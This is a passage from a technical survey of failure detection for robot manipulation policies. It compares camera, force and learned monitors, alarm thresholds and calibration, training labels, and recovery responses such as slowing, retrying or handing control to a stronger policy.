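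Shorter chunks alone raised the success rate by 4 percentage points. The monitor raised it by almost 8 for the same computing time, which suggests that re-planning when something goes wrong works better than re-planning on a fixed schedule. But the monitor's gain includes the effect of the steered prediction, and success rates do not show how many of the rescued runs involved sudden failures. On MetaWorld, a second simulated benchmark, success rose from 48.7% to either 58.7% or 64.4%; Pan and colleagues give both figures.

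*Open-Loop Planning, Closed-Loop Verification* (2026) describes a similar system. In one example, the arm missed a bowl partway through a chunk. A small verifying network detected the miss, the policy replanned, and the second attempt succeeded. A policy that executed all 64 motions of its chunk without checking continued after the miss.

A robot can also adjust a chunk without cutting it short. Sendai, Alvarez and Matsushima (2025), in *Leave No Observation Behind*, train a small network that uses the latest observation to correct every planned motion. On fast-moving simulated tasks, these corrections raised the success rate by 23 percentage points over a method that only makes successive chunks fit together. On a LIBERO suite, the gain was 7 points. The network needs no alarm or threshold, but small corrections help only while the plan still makes sense, and it no longer does once the object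 is on the floor.

*RC-NF* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera-based monitor that responds within 100 milliseconds. The monitor tracks the object's outline and the robot's joints and gripper, and learns from successful demonstrations how they normally move together. It scores how improbable their current combination is and compares that score with a fixed threshold for each task.

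In one of Zhou and colleagues' simulated tests, the gripper's friction drops to zero while it holds an object. Xu and colleagues' detector had reacted to slips in some of their own tests, but here it gave moments after the change a higher score than moments before it only 67% of the time. GPT-5, a general-purpose model, reached 89%, but such models take several seconds to answer. Zhou and colleagues report that their monitor outperformed both on all three kinds of anomaly they tested. In a trial on a real robot, they took a ball out of the gripper by hand and put it on the table. The monitor's score rose, and the arm returned to its starting position before resuming the task.

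### What force and touch sensors can still prevent

A force sensor measures contact directly, typically hundreds of times per second, whereas a camera shows it only through its effect on motion. Contact usually changes the force reading by a large amount, so a fixed threshold on the latest reading works well. If readings in free air have a standard deviation of about 1 newton, a contact force of 20 newtons shifts a single reading by about 20 standard deviations.

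A force threshold is hard to set because normal work also produces forces. Pressing a button or closing a drawer requires a push, and accelerating a 2-kilogram load at 5 metres per second squared takes 10 newtons. The threshold has to be above these forces unless the controller can predict and subtract them.

Consider again the arm that moves at 0.5 metres per second, reacts in 4 milliseconds and brakes evenly over 100 milliseconds. Its controller behaves like a spring, so after contact with a rigid surface the pushing force peaks at about

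F₀ + kv(r + b/2),

where F₀ is the alarm threshold, k the controller's stiffness (2,000 newtons per metre), v the speed, r the reaction time and b the braking time. A threshold of 20 newtons gives a peak of 20 + 4 + 50 = 74 newtons. Even a perfect sensor with a threshold of zero would only lower this to the earlier figure of 54.

The formula covers the push from the controller but not the impact from the arm's momentum. The impact force peaks at v√(Km), where K is the stiffness of the contact and m is the arm's effective mass. With assumed values of 50,000 newtons per metre and 5 kilograms, the peak is 250 newtons and comes 16 milliseconds after contact, when braking has barely begun. A force alarm cannot prevent this first impact, but it can prevent the sustained push that follows, which might trap a hand or crush a carton.

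A slip leaves a little more time if the grip is only slightly too weak. The 300-gram cup in the earlier example needs 2.9 newtons from each finger. At 2.5 newtons it accelerates downwards at about 1.5 metres per second squared and takes 0.2 seconds to slide through fingers that cover 3 cm of its side. After 0.05 seconds it has slipped only 2 mm, and a touch sensor that triggers a tighter grip by then can keep the cup from falling. A camera monitor with a delay of 0.1 seconds would still leave half of the 0.2 seconds to respond. A monitor that produces one score per half-second chunk would raise the alarm too late in 70% of cases.

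These times are optimistic because many objects slide more easily once they start moving. If the fingers open completely, the cup falls out of the grip in less than 0.08 seconds.

### Detecting the slide before the fall

An object on a fast-moving plate usually begins to slide or turn before it falls off. Shangguan and colleagues measured the last moment at which an emergency stop could prevent the fall, and trained a monitor to raise the alarm before then. The monitor uses two cameras to measure how the object moves relative to the plate. It combines this with the arm's position, joint angles and joint speeds over the last five time steps, and with its own recent risk estimates.

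The monitor outputs a risk between 0 and 1, and the alarm sounds at 0.5. In the training data, the risk is 0.5 at the last moment when stopping would still help and 1 when the object falls, with a smooth curve in between. Values between 0.5 and 1 therefore mark the period when the object is still on the plate but a stop would come too late. Shangguan and colleagues count an alarm during this period as false.

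| Test | Runs collected | Share of alarms that were correct and in time | Average alarm time (share of the time up to the last useful stop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 5,775 | 99.5% | 92% |
| Real robot | 254 | 94.4% | 93% |

The table gives the most precise version in each setting. The monitor also missed very few failures outright, with a detection rate of 99.5% in simulation and 98.5% on the real robot. These rates exclude alarms that came too late, so the share of correct alarms is the better guide.

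Shangguan and colleagues treat a late but still timely alarm as ideal because the robot then loses little working time, but such an alarm also leaves little time to respond. In one of their real runs, the object fell after 0.86 seconds, so the remaining 7% would be about 0.06 seconds, or about two camera images. Any delay not included in the tests would have to fit within those 0.06 seconds.

The monitor raises an alarm when its latest score crosses a fixed threshold, as the rule of thumb recommends for sudden failures. But that score depends heavily on earlier risk estimates. When Shangguan and colleagues removed those estimates from the input, the monitor flagged nearly every run, and only 31% of its alarms were correct. Ten versions of Xu and colleagues' detector also flagged every run.

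A robot can also respond to rising risk by slowing down instead of stopping. In a trial on the real robot, Shangguan and colleagues slowed the arm in proportion to the risk, down to a minimum speed at a risk of 0.5. The motion that had ended in a fall after 0.86 seconds then succeeded in 1.3 seconds, 0.1 seconds longer than planned. Moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8 seconds. This is a single example, and the method has so far handled only one object on a flat plate. Finding the last useful moment for a stop is also laborious on a real robot.

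### Judging a chunk before the robot executes it

Sometimes the scene looks normal but the next action chunk will cause the failure. *ReAP* addresses this with two networks, a detector and a predictor. The detector estimates the risk from the current images. The predictor takes the detector's summary of those images and the first motions of the proposed chunk (ten for most policies), and estimates what the summary will be after the robot executes them. The detector's final layer converts this predicted summary into a future risk. The alarm sounds if either risk crosses its own threshold.

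The next table shows the number of alarms in 150 runs per policy on the ten long LIBERO tasks, with each threshold set for a 15% false-alarm rate.

| Alarm from | OpenVLA: failed runs | OpenVLA: successful runs | π0: failed runs | π0: successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both networks | 41 | 6 | 38 | 1 |
| Predictor only | 17 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Detector only | 4 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Neither | 13 | 54 | 9 | 87 |

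Together, the predictor and the detector caught 83% of OpenVLA's failures and 85% of π0's. They also gave false alarms in 28% of OpenVLA's successful runs, since two monitors that each allow 15% can together reach 30%. Only the predictor caught some failures in which the images still looked plausible, and only the detector caught some that were already visible, such as tipped objects and failed insertions.

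The predictor uses the proposed motions. When the researchers replaced each chunk of motions with one from another run of the same task, the predictor's balanced accuracy on OpenVLA fell from 76% to 67%. There is weaker evidence that looking ahead gives earlier warnings. For π0, the predictor and the detector raised their alarms at almost the same time on average, and predicting ten motions ahead was hardly better than predicting one.

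In detected failures, the alarm came before the estimated start of the failure by an average of 8.1% of the run for OpenVLA and 4.5% for π0. A failed run lasts 535 frames, so at 20 frames per second these leads are about 2.2 and 1.2 seconds. The 1.2-second lead is only slightly longer than the 1.05 seconds needed for an automatic stop in the earlier example, and individual leads vary around these averages.

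On a real robot running π0.5, balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes, with 40 test runs per task. The system only recorded the alarms, so the tests do not show whether acting on them would have prevented failures. The predictor adds about 14 milliseconds to each policy prediction. The detector takes about 10 milliseconds and does not have to wait for the policy, so it can also check images in the middle of a chunk.

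*ReAP* describes a more specialised monitor, ContactGuard, that runs only when the gripper is about to close, a moment when many sudden failures begin. It takes 19 milliseconds to predict the state after contact and judge whether the grasp will fail.

### How training labels blur the moment of failure

A monitor can react quickly to a sudden failure only if its score changes sharply when the trouble begins. Many monitors are trained on runs labelled only "success" or "failure", and the simplest approach applies that label to every step. If a robot works well for ten seconds and then drops a block, this approach labels those ten seconds of healthy behaviour as failure.

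For example, suppose all runs are equally long and failing runs look healthy for the first 40% of their length. If half of all runs fail, 29% of the healthy-looking steps come from failing runs and so carry a failure label, and a well-trained network will give healthy-looking steps a score of about 0.29. When the failure begins, the score jumps to 1 from 0.29 instead of from 0. If 90% of runs fail, it jumps only from 0.78 to 1, and a little noise can hide the change.

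Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, recover the moment of failure without labelling individual steps. Their training has two parts. The first compares only the highest score s in a failed run with the highest in a successful run, and applies the penalty

max(0, m − max s(failed) + max s(successful)),

where m is the desired gap between the two. The network can satisfy this by raising its score at one telling moment and leaving the healthy steps alone. The second part finds the sharpest rise in the score of each failed run and pushes the average score after it above the average before it.

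The sharpest rise was close to the actual start of the failure. The table gives the average position of each moment as a share of the run.

| Policy | Annotated start of the failure | Sharpest rise in the score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 40.1% | 41.7% | 50.8% |
| π0 | 47.8% | 47.0% | 54.6% |

GPT-5.2 made the annotations from video, and four human raters agreed with it in 91% of their judgements. These are averages, so errors in individual runs may be larger and partly cancel out. In one example, the score rose most sharply when a book began to slip from the gripper and peaked when the book fell.

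The method raised balanced accuracy by 19.4 percentage points for OpenVLA and 18.6 for π0, compared with applying the failure label to every step. On average, its alarms came 2 to 8% of a run before the annotated start of the failure. The MLP version of *SAFE*, which adds up its outputs during the run, gave late alarms in three of the four settings, by as much as 27% of a run.

*FailureSpot* instead uses a small number of labels for individual steps. It first trains a detector on rough signs of trouble in the planned motions. People then label the steps in the 15% of training runs about which the detector is least certain. On unfamiliar tasks, the detector scored a failing step higher than a healthy one 90.5% of the time for π0 and 85.8% for π0-FAST, compared with 76.6% and 81.9% for the better version of *SAFE*. For OpenVLA, *SAFE* was slightly ahead, at 67.7% to 66.5%.

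The human labels were essential. With the rough signs alone, the detector for π0 reached only 31%, far worse than guessing. Labelling randomly chosen runs raised this to 78%, and labelling the uncertain runs instead added about 12 percentage points.

Labels can change gradually and still improve a detector. *ReAP* uses labels that rise in a straight line from 0 at the start of a failed run to 1 at the end. A straight line is wrong for a sudden drop, but it worked better than a constant label of 1. The detector's balanced accuracy on OpenVLA rose from 67% to 74%, and the average alarm moved from 95% of the way through a failed run to 45%, with missed failures counted as alarms at the end. Shangguan and colleagues found that labels that jumped in a single step made their monitor flag every run, while a smooth curve through the same key moments worked almost perfectly. They suggest that gradual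 labels help the network learn how close a healthy-looking state is to the point of no return.

Most of this evidence comes from mixed or slow failures. For example, the three failure types that *FailureSpot* describes all last for many steps. Detecting the start of a stall is useful, but it does not prove that the same detector would react quickly to a drop.

### Failures without a warning

How predictable a sudden failure is depends on its cause. Some failures have a physical sign, such as an object sliding before it falls, and others show in the planned motion, such as a gripper heading for the wrong side of a handle. If someone bumps the table or a handle breaks, there may be no earlier sign. *ReAP* cannot predict such events because its predictions rely on the assumption that the scene will change only as it usually does after the proposed motions.

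No published figure shows what share of sudden failures is predictable. The strongest results, by Shangguan and colleagues, come from a task in which nearly everything that matters is visible from two cameras and follows from the robot's own motion, so they probably overstate how predictable drops and collisions are in a kitchen.

When a failure gives no warning, the robot has to move in a way that limits harm. Speed has the largest effect. If the arm in the force example moves at 0.25 metres per second and brakes at the same rate, the peak push falls from 74 to about 35 newtons, a bigger improvement than a perfect force sensor would give at full speed. The lower speed also reduces the first blow from 250 to 125 newtons. Padding that makes the contact ten times softer would reduce the blow at full speed to about 79 newtons.

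Lower speed also reduces the clearance the robot needs. The arm in the earlier example needed 33 cm to detect an obstacle and stop. At half the speed it needs only about 14 cm, so it can stop just short of a hand that appears 15 cm away, not counting any safety margin.

Force limits help with sustained pushes. If the controller limits force to 30 newtons, a carton caught in a drawer is pushed no harder than that, even if no monitor detects the jam. The limit doesn't protect against the initial impact, and it must be high enough for the robot to do its task. Carrying objects low also helps, since a glass that falls 10 cm lands with a third of the energy of one that falls 30 cm.

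These limits slow every run, even when nothing goes wrong. A monitor such as the one by Shangguan and colleagues can slow the arm only when the risk rises, but it won't do so ahead of a bump it failed to predict. Engineers can still vary the limits according to what the robot carries and how close people are, since cameras can usually detect both beforehand.

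## Can one monitor serve both kinds, and what should follow an alarm?

A robot may stall in one run and drop a cup in the next, so its monitor has to detect both kinds of failure. *A Binary Control Chart to Detect Small Jumps* (2010) concludes from fifty years of proposals that no single alarm rule is equally sensitive to small, moderate and large shifts. The usual solution in quality control is to run two rules on the same measurements and raise an alarm when either is triggered.

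### A fast rule and a slow rule side by side

In 1982, James Lucas described a scheme that adds a threshold on the latest value to a CUSUM, which speeds up the detection of large shifts. Morais and Pacheco, in *Combined CUSUM–Shewhart Schemes for Binomial Data*, make the same case for counts, such as the number of faulty items in a batch. The combination needs almost no computing resources because it stores only the current sum.

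The next table shows what a robot monitor would gain. It assumes independent, normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, and allows false alarms in 5% of healthy 50-step runs. The combined scheme splits this allowance into 1% for the latest-score threshold and 4% for the CUSUM, which has a slack of 0.25. The figures are approximate because they treat false alarms as equally likely at every step.

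| Rule | Average delay, shift of 0.5 | Average delay, shift of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest-score threshold alone | 204 steps | 1.2 steps |
| CUSUM alone | 31 steps | 2.8 steps |
| Both, alarm from either | 33 steps | 1.5 steps |

Running the CUSUM and the threshold together detects the small shift about two steps later than the CUSUM alone, and the large shift about a quarter of a step later than the threshold alone. An engineer who doesn't know which kind of shift to expect loses very little detection speed by running both.

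### Dividing the false-alarm budget

Adding a second rule adds a second source of false alarms. If each rule raises a false alarm in 5% of successful runs, the pair raises one in 10% of them if the false alarms never overlap, 9.75% if they are independent, and 5% if they always occur in the same runs. The two networks in *ReAP* came close to the worst case, no overlap, on one policy.

Splitting the budget in advance avoids this. With 1% for the fast rule and 4% for the slow one, the total cannot exceed 5%, however the two are related. But a strict limit needs many calibration runs. The conformal formula gives a finite threshold only if there are at least 1/α − 1 successful runs, which is 99 for a limit of 1% and 24 for a limit of 4%. The same runs can serve both rules, so 99 are enough in total. The slow threshold is then the fourth highest of the 99 peak scores and the fast threshold is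 the highest, so a single odd run can determine how sensitive the fast rule is.

If 99 runs are too many, the engineer can calibrate the two rules as one. The monitor divides each score by its own fixed scale, chosen using other runs, and takes the larger result at every step. The peaks of this combined score across the successful runs set a single threshold. A total false-alarm limit of 5% then needs only 19 runs. The scales determine how the false alarms are split between the two rules, but neither rule has a guaranteed limit of its own.

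A stricter limit delays the slow rule more than the fast one. In the example above, tightening the limit from 4% to 1% would delay the CUSUM by about 11 steps on the small shift, but the latest-score threshold by only 0.2 steps on the large one. This favours giving most of the budget to the slow rule, as long as sudden failures produce large shifts. If a slipping cup raises the score by only two standard deviations, the fast rule needs a larger share.

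Severity can outweigh this. Suppose that in 1,000 runs a robot drops 20 objects and stalls 80 times, and that each drop loses an hour of work and each stall loses two minutes. If moving one percentage point of the budget to the fast rule prevents one more drop but misses five more stalls, the move saves a net 50 minutes. If the objects were soft toys and each drop lost only two minutes, the same move would lose a net 8 minutes.

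The total number of false alarms that is acceptable depends on the response. An alarm that slows the arm for a second does little damage even if it sounds in many healthy runs, but one that ends the run and calls a person must sound in far fewer of them.

### Either alarm or both?

Sentinel stops the robot when either detector raises an alarm, while FIPER waits until both its scores are high. Römer and colleagues tested both rules on FIPER's scores for unfamiliar scenes and scattered plans, using three kinds of threshold.

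| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes left alone | Average alarm time (share of time limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | Percentile at each step | 91% | 65% | 30% |
| Both scores | Conformal band | 72% | 84% | 47% |
| Both scores | Constant | 59% | 87% | 45% |
| Either score | Percentile at each step | 100% | 5% | 2% |
| Either score | Conformal band | 98% | 18% | 8% |
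| Either score | Constant | 93% | 43% | 20% |

The most useful comparison is between the first row and the last. Accepting an alarm from either score under a constant threshold caught two more failures in every hundred and raised the alarm earlier by a tenth of the time limit. It also gave 22 more false alarms in every hundred successful runs. Römer and colleagues recommend it where a failure could endanger people or damage expensive items, so their criterion is severity rather than speed.

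False alarms occurred in 57% of successful runs, far more than the calibration would suggest. Römer and colleagues averaged their results over targets of 1% to 10%, and even at 10%, two constant thresholds should together give false alarms in at most 20% of successful runs. Many of the test scenes differed from the calibration scenes, which removes the guarantee. They also trained the novelty score on the calibration runs, so those runs probably scored as less novel than any new run would. Raising an alarm only when both scores crossed their thresholds cut the false alarms to 13%, mainly by ignoring scenes that were new but harmless.

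A rule that raises an alarm only when both scores pass their thresholds also has a simpler guarantee. Its false-alarm rate cannot exceed the lower of the two scores' limits, so the allowed rate does not have to be divided between them.

Requiring both alarms doesn't suit a fast rule paired with a slow one, because the alarm for a slipping cup would have to wait for the CUSUM and the fast rule would add nothing. It makes sense when two scores give different evidence of the same failure. If each score covers failures that the other misses, accepting either alarm makes sense.

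### Two scores with different memories

*VLA-FAIL* raises an alarm when either of its two scores is too high. The first score is computed from the policy's last internal features before its output. The policies start each action chunk from random noise, which also changes these features, so the monitor always uses the same noise sample. For each planned motion in the chunk, it measures how far the features lie from their average in the training data, allowing for their normal spread. The score is the largest of these distances, and the alarm rule uses only the latest value.

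The second score compares the gripper positions in successive chunks over the period both cover. The monitor divides the average disagreement by the distance the gripper is about to travel, because an error of one centimetre matters more during a slow insertion than during a fast reach. It then takes an exponentially weighted mean, with a weight of 0.1 on the newest value.

This reverses the rule of thumb. The smoothed score is used for erratic behaviour, since a healthy policy may change its plan once and only repeated changes indicate failure. The unsmoothed score is used for early warning, and it also did better on endless retries, which are slow failures.

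The tests covered six real tasks and the policies π0.5 and X-VLA, with roughly 80 runs for each combination. The table gives the share of failures caught, then the share of successful runs left alone, for five of the combinations.

| Task and policy | Disagreement score | Feature score | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, X-VLA | 47% / 100% | 7% / 100% | 52% / 100% |
| Stack T, π0.5 | 35% / 100% | 53% / 100% | 66% / 100% |
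| Mixer, π0.5 | 17% / 100% | 24% / 100% | 33% / 100% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 50% / 75% | 61% / 88% | 69% / 67% |
| Kitchen, π0.5 | 89% / 93% | 1% / 95% | 89% / 88% |

On Stack T, only about 22% of failures set off both scores, so the pair caught many more than either score alone, with no false alarms. On Drawer, about 42% of failures set off both, so the second score added little. But the false alarms there hardly overlapped, so separate rates of 25% and 12% became a combined rate of 33%.

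Some of the low detection rates come from the calibration. With a 5% limit and only 20 successful runs, the threshold is at or near the highest calibration score, so one outlier can raise it until the detector detects almost nothing. This probably happened to the feature score on Kitchen.

Measures that don't depend on a threshold test the scores more fairly, and the combination has less of an advantage on them. On LIBERO-Plus, the disagreement score alone separated failures from successes slightly better than the combination for both policies. The combination gave clearly earlier alarms for X-VLA but not for π0.5. Its main benefit is still that it is reliable from task to task.

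The monitor adds only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each prediction. It can miss a policy that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because then the features look familiar and successive plans agree.

### Limits on both false alarms and late detections

Podolinsky and colleagues' stricter calibration procedure limits late and missed detections as well as false alarms. Their monitor, VLA-TuG, uses a network with memory to process the policy's internal features and outputs a failure score and a predicted failure type.

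Its training labels are unusual in that they mark every step of a failed run up to the failure time as failing. Training leaves out all later steps because Podolinsky and colleagues reasoned that these would train a monitor to recognise runs that have already failed, when it needs to recognise runs that are about to fail.

They measured the share of failures caught no later than the failure time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Guessing at the start of each run would score 20%. On simulated tasks that required an unfamiliar skill, the four ways of labelling failed runs scored as follows.

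| Steps labelled as failing | Score |
|---|---|
| All steps up to the failure | 39% |
| The last 2.4 seconds before the failure | 26% |
| All steps of the run | 22% |
| The last 2.4 seconds and everything after | 17% |

This seems to conflict with the finding of Park and colleagues that labelling healthy steps as failing blurs the moment of failure, but the two tests measure different abilities. Here any alarm before the failure time counts, even one at the first step, so a monitor can do well by recognising situations in which the policy tends to fail. The most common failure in these tasks was acting on the wrong object, which accounted for 37% of failures and appeared after 5.8 seconds on average. A monitor that forecasts such mistakes may not react to a sudden failure such as a cup slipping.

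VLA-TuG's advantage over earlier detectors also depends on how new the task is. On unfamiliar skills, VLA-TuG scored 39% and the LSTM version of *SAFE* scored 30%. On new tasks that used familiar skills, both scored 40%. On a real robot with eight tasks, VLA-TuG scored 48% on familiar tasks and 26% on unfamiliar ones, compared with 45% and 25% for *SAFE*. Both detectors' scores on the unfamiliar tasks were not far above guessing.

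To set the threshold, the engineer chooses a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum rate of early detection. The procedure then works through 181 candidate thresholds:

1. It counts the false alarms among successful calibration runs, and the late or missing alarms among failed ones.
2. It calculates how likely counts this low would be if the true rates broke the limits.
3. It accepts the threshold only if that probability is at most 0.25% for both limits.
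4. Among the accepted thresholds, it picks the one with the most early detections. If it accepts none, it sets no threshold.

The 0.25% comes from dividing a total error probability of 10% among 40 starting points for the search. This makes the test so strict that, with 80 successful calibration runs and a false-alarm limit of 20%, a threshold passes only if it gives at most 6 false alarms, or 7.5%.

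The next table shows the average results in the splits where the procedure accepted a threshold. Each pair gives the false-alarm rate and the early-detection rate.

| Limits | Splits with a threshold | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 15%, at least 15% | 7 of 14 | 5.3%, 39.2% | 9.8%, 27.1% |
| At most 20%, at least 35% | 7 of 14 | 10.4%, 58.1% | 15.5%, 37.0% |
| At most 30%, at least 45% | 7 of 14 | 15.2%, 68.2% | 24.5%, 50.6% |
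| At most 50%, at least 65% | 10 of 14 | 31.1%, 84.5% | 59.2%, 77.6% |

On familiar tasks, both limits held every time. On unfamiliar tasks, where neither limit is guaranteed, the false-alarm limit held in 40 to 86% of these splits and the detection limit in 57 to 90%. Ordinary conformal calibration with the same false-alarm targets kept the false-alarm rate within its target in at most 21% of splits.

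Much of that difference comes from the wide safety margin. The second row is close to the earlier result of ordinary conformal calibration with a 10% target. An engineer could get similar alarms by setting the simpler method to target half the false-alarm rate. The joint procedure adds a tested minimum for early detection, and a refusal when the data cannot support that minimum.

The predicted type of failure is less reliable than the alarm. Podolinsky and colleagues sorted failures into ten types, such as a failed grasp, a displaced object or a lack of progress, and merged the rare ones for scoring. On new simulated tasks, the top guess at the first alarm was right 26% of the time, averaged over the types, compared with 14% by chance. The top three guesses included the right type 60% of the time, compared with 43% by chance. On unfamiliar real tasks, the top guess was right 22% of the time,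 compared with 20% by chance.

Podolinsky and colleagues suggest preparing for the riskiest of the three most likely types. This is a cautious way to use a weak prediction, but the top three of seven types will often include a dangerous one, so the robot may choose its strongest response more often than necessary.

### Matching the response to the failure

The time left after an alarm limits the choice of response. When the fast rule triggers the alarm, the robot usually has to react before the problem can be diagnosed, whereas the slow rule may leave several seconds to examine the scene. The table suggests a first response for some common cases.

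| Situation | First response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The arm is about to hit something | Stop or move away | Little time is left |
| The arm is pressing on a carton | Back away | Holding still keeps up the pressure |
| A cup is slipping | Tighten the grip and slow down gently | Stopping the arm does not stop the cup |
| The arm has stalled in free air | Hold still, then retry from another position | Waiting does little harm |
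| The gripper keeps missing in the same way | Retry with a different approach, then ask a person | An identical retry will probably miss again |
| The policy has chosen the wrong object | Pause and ask a person | The policy may choose it again |

Stopping is not always safe. Consider again the 300-gram cup, which two fingers hold with 3.5 newtons each and a friction coefficient of 0.5. If the arm is lowering the cup at 0.5 metres per second and brakes evenly, each finger needs a force of

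F = m(g + a) / (2μ),

where a is the deceleration. Braking over 0.4 seconds requires 3.3 newtons, so the cup stays in the grip. Braking over 0.1 seconds requires 4.4 newtons, and the cup slips. The faster stop is better if a hand is in the way, but it can cause the very drop that a monitor for slipping objects should prevent. A stop can also leave a kettle tilted in mid-pour or a pan over a hot burner. For a robot that is holding something, a safer default is often to slow down, lower the object onto a surface and only then let go.

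A correction can also be more precise than a general retry. In one simulated run, VLA-TuG raised an alarm before the robot could put a bowl into the wrong compartment of a drainer. The system paused the policy, moved the gripper towards the correct side and let the policy continue, and the run succeeded. On the real robot, a similar nudge towards a mushroom turned a missed grasp into a successful one. Podolinsky and colleagues present both examples as demonstrations and did not measure how often such corrections work.

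### Handing over to a stronger policy

If the current policy is the problem, another one can take over. *AEGIS* (Chen, 2026) tested this on a simulated LIBERO suite. A small VLA with 450 million parameters controlled the robot while a monitor read its internal features. After an alarm, π0.5, with 4.14 billion parameters, took over at the end of the current chunk and stayed in control for at least three chunks of ten motions. The system allowed no handover in the first fifth of a run.

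Chen ran every method from the same 700 starting conditions. The small policy alone failed 646 times and succeeded 54 times.

| Method | Failures recovered | Successes disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Handover at alarms | 10.1% | 10 of 54 |
| The same amount of handover, timed without the monitor | 4.6% | 17 of 54 |
| Handover at random moments | 5.1% | 10 of 54 |
| Going back to an earlier state and retrying | 15.5% | Not given |
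| Stronger policy throughout | 31.9% | Not given |

Timing handovers with the monitor roughly doubled the recoveries compared with timing them without it, for the same use of the stronger policy (38% of steps). The size of this advantage is uncertain because the simulator can give different results from the same start. When Chen resampled the results from repeated runs, the median advantage fell from 5.4 to 2.5 percentage points but never reversed.

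Returning to an earlier state and retrying recovered more runs than calling for help. Chen mostly says that the small policy makes the retry, but one passage says that a strong policy does, so it is unclear how much the retry itself helped. A real robot also cannot restore a spilled drink or a broken glass to an earlier state.

The small policy rarely succeeded in this test, so the count of spoiled successes understates the harm that handovers could do to a better policy. The handovers spoiled 19% of the small policy's successes and rescued 10% of its failures. If those rates stayed the same, handing over would spoil more runs than it rescued for any policy that already succeeds more than about 35% of the time. For a policy with a 90% success rate, it would rescue about 10 runs in 1,000 and spoil about 167.
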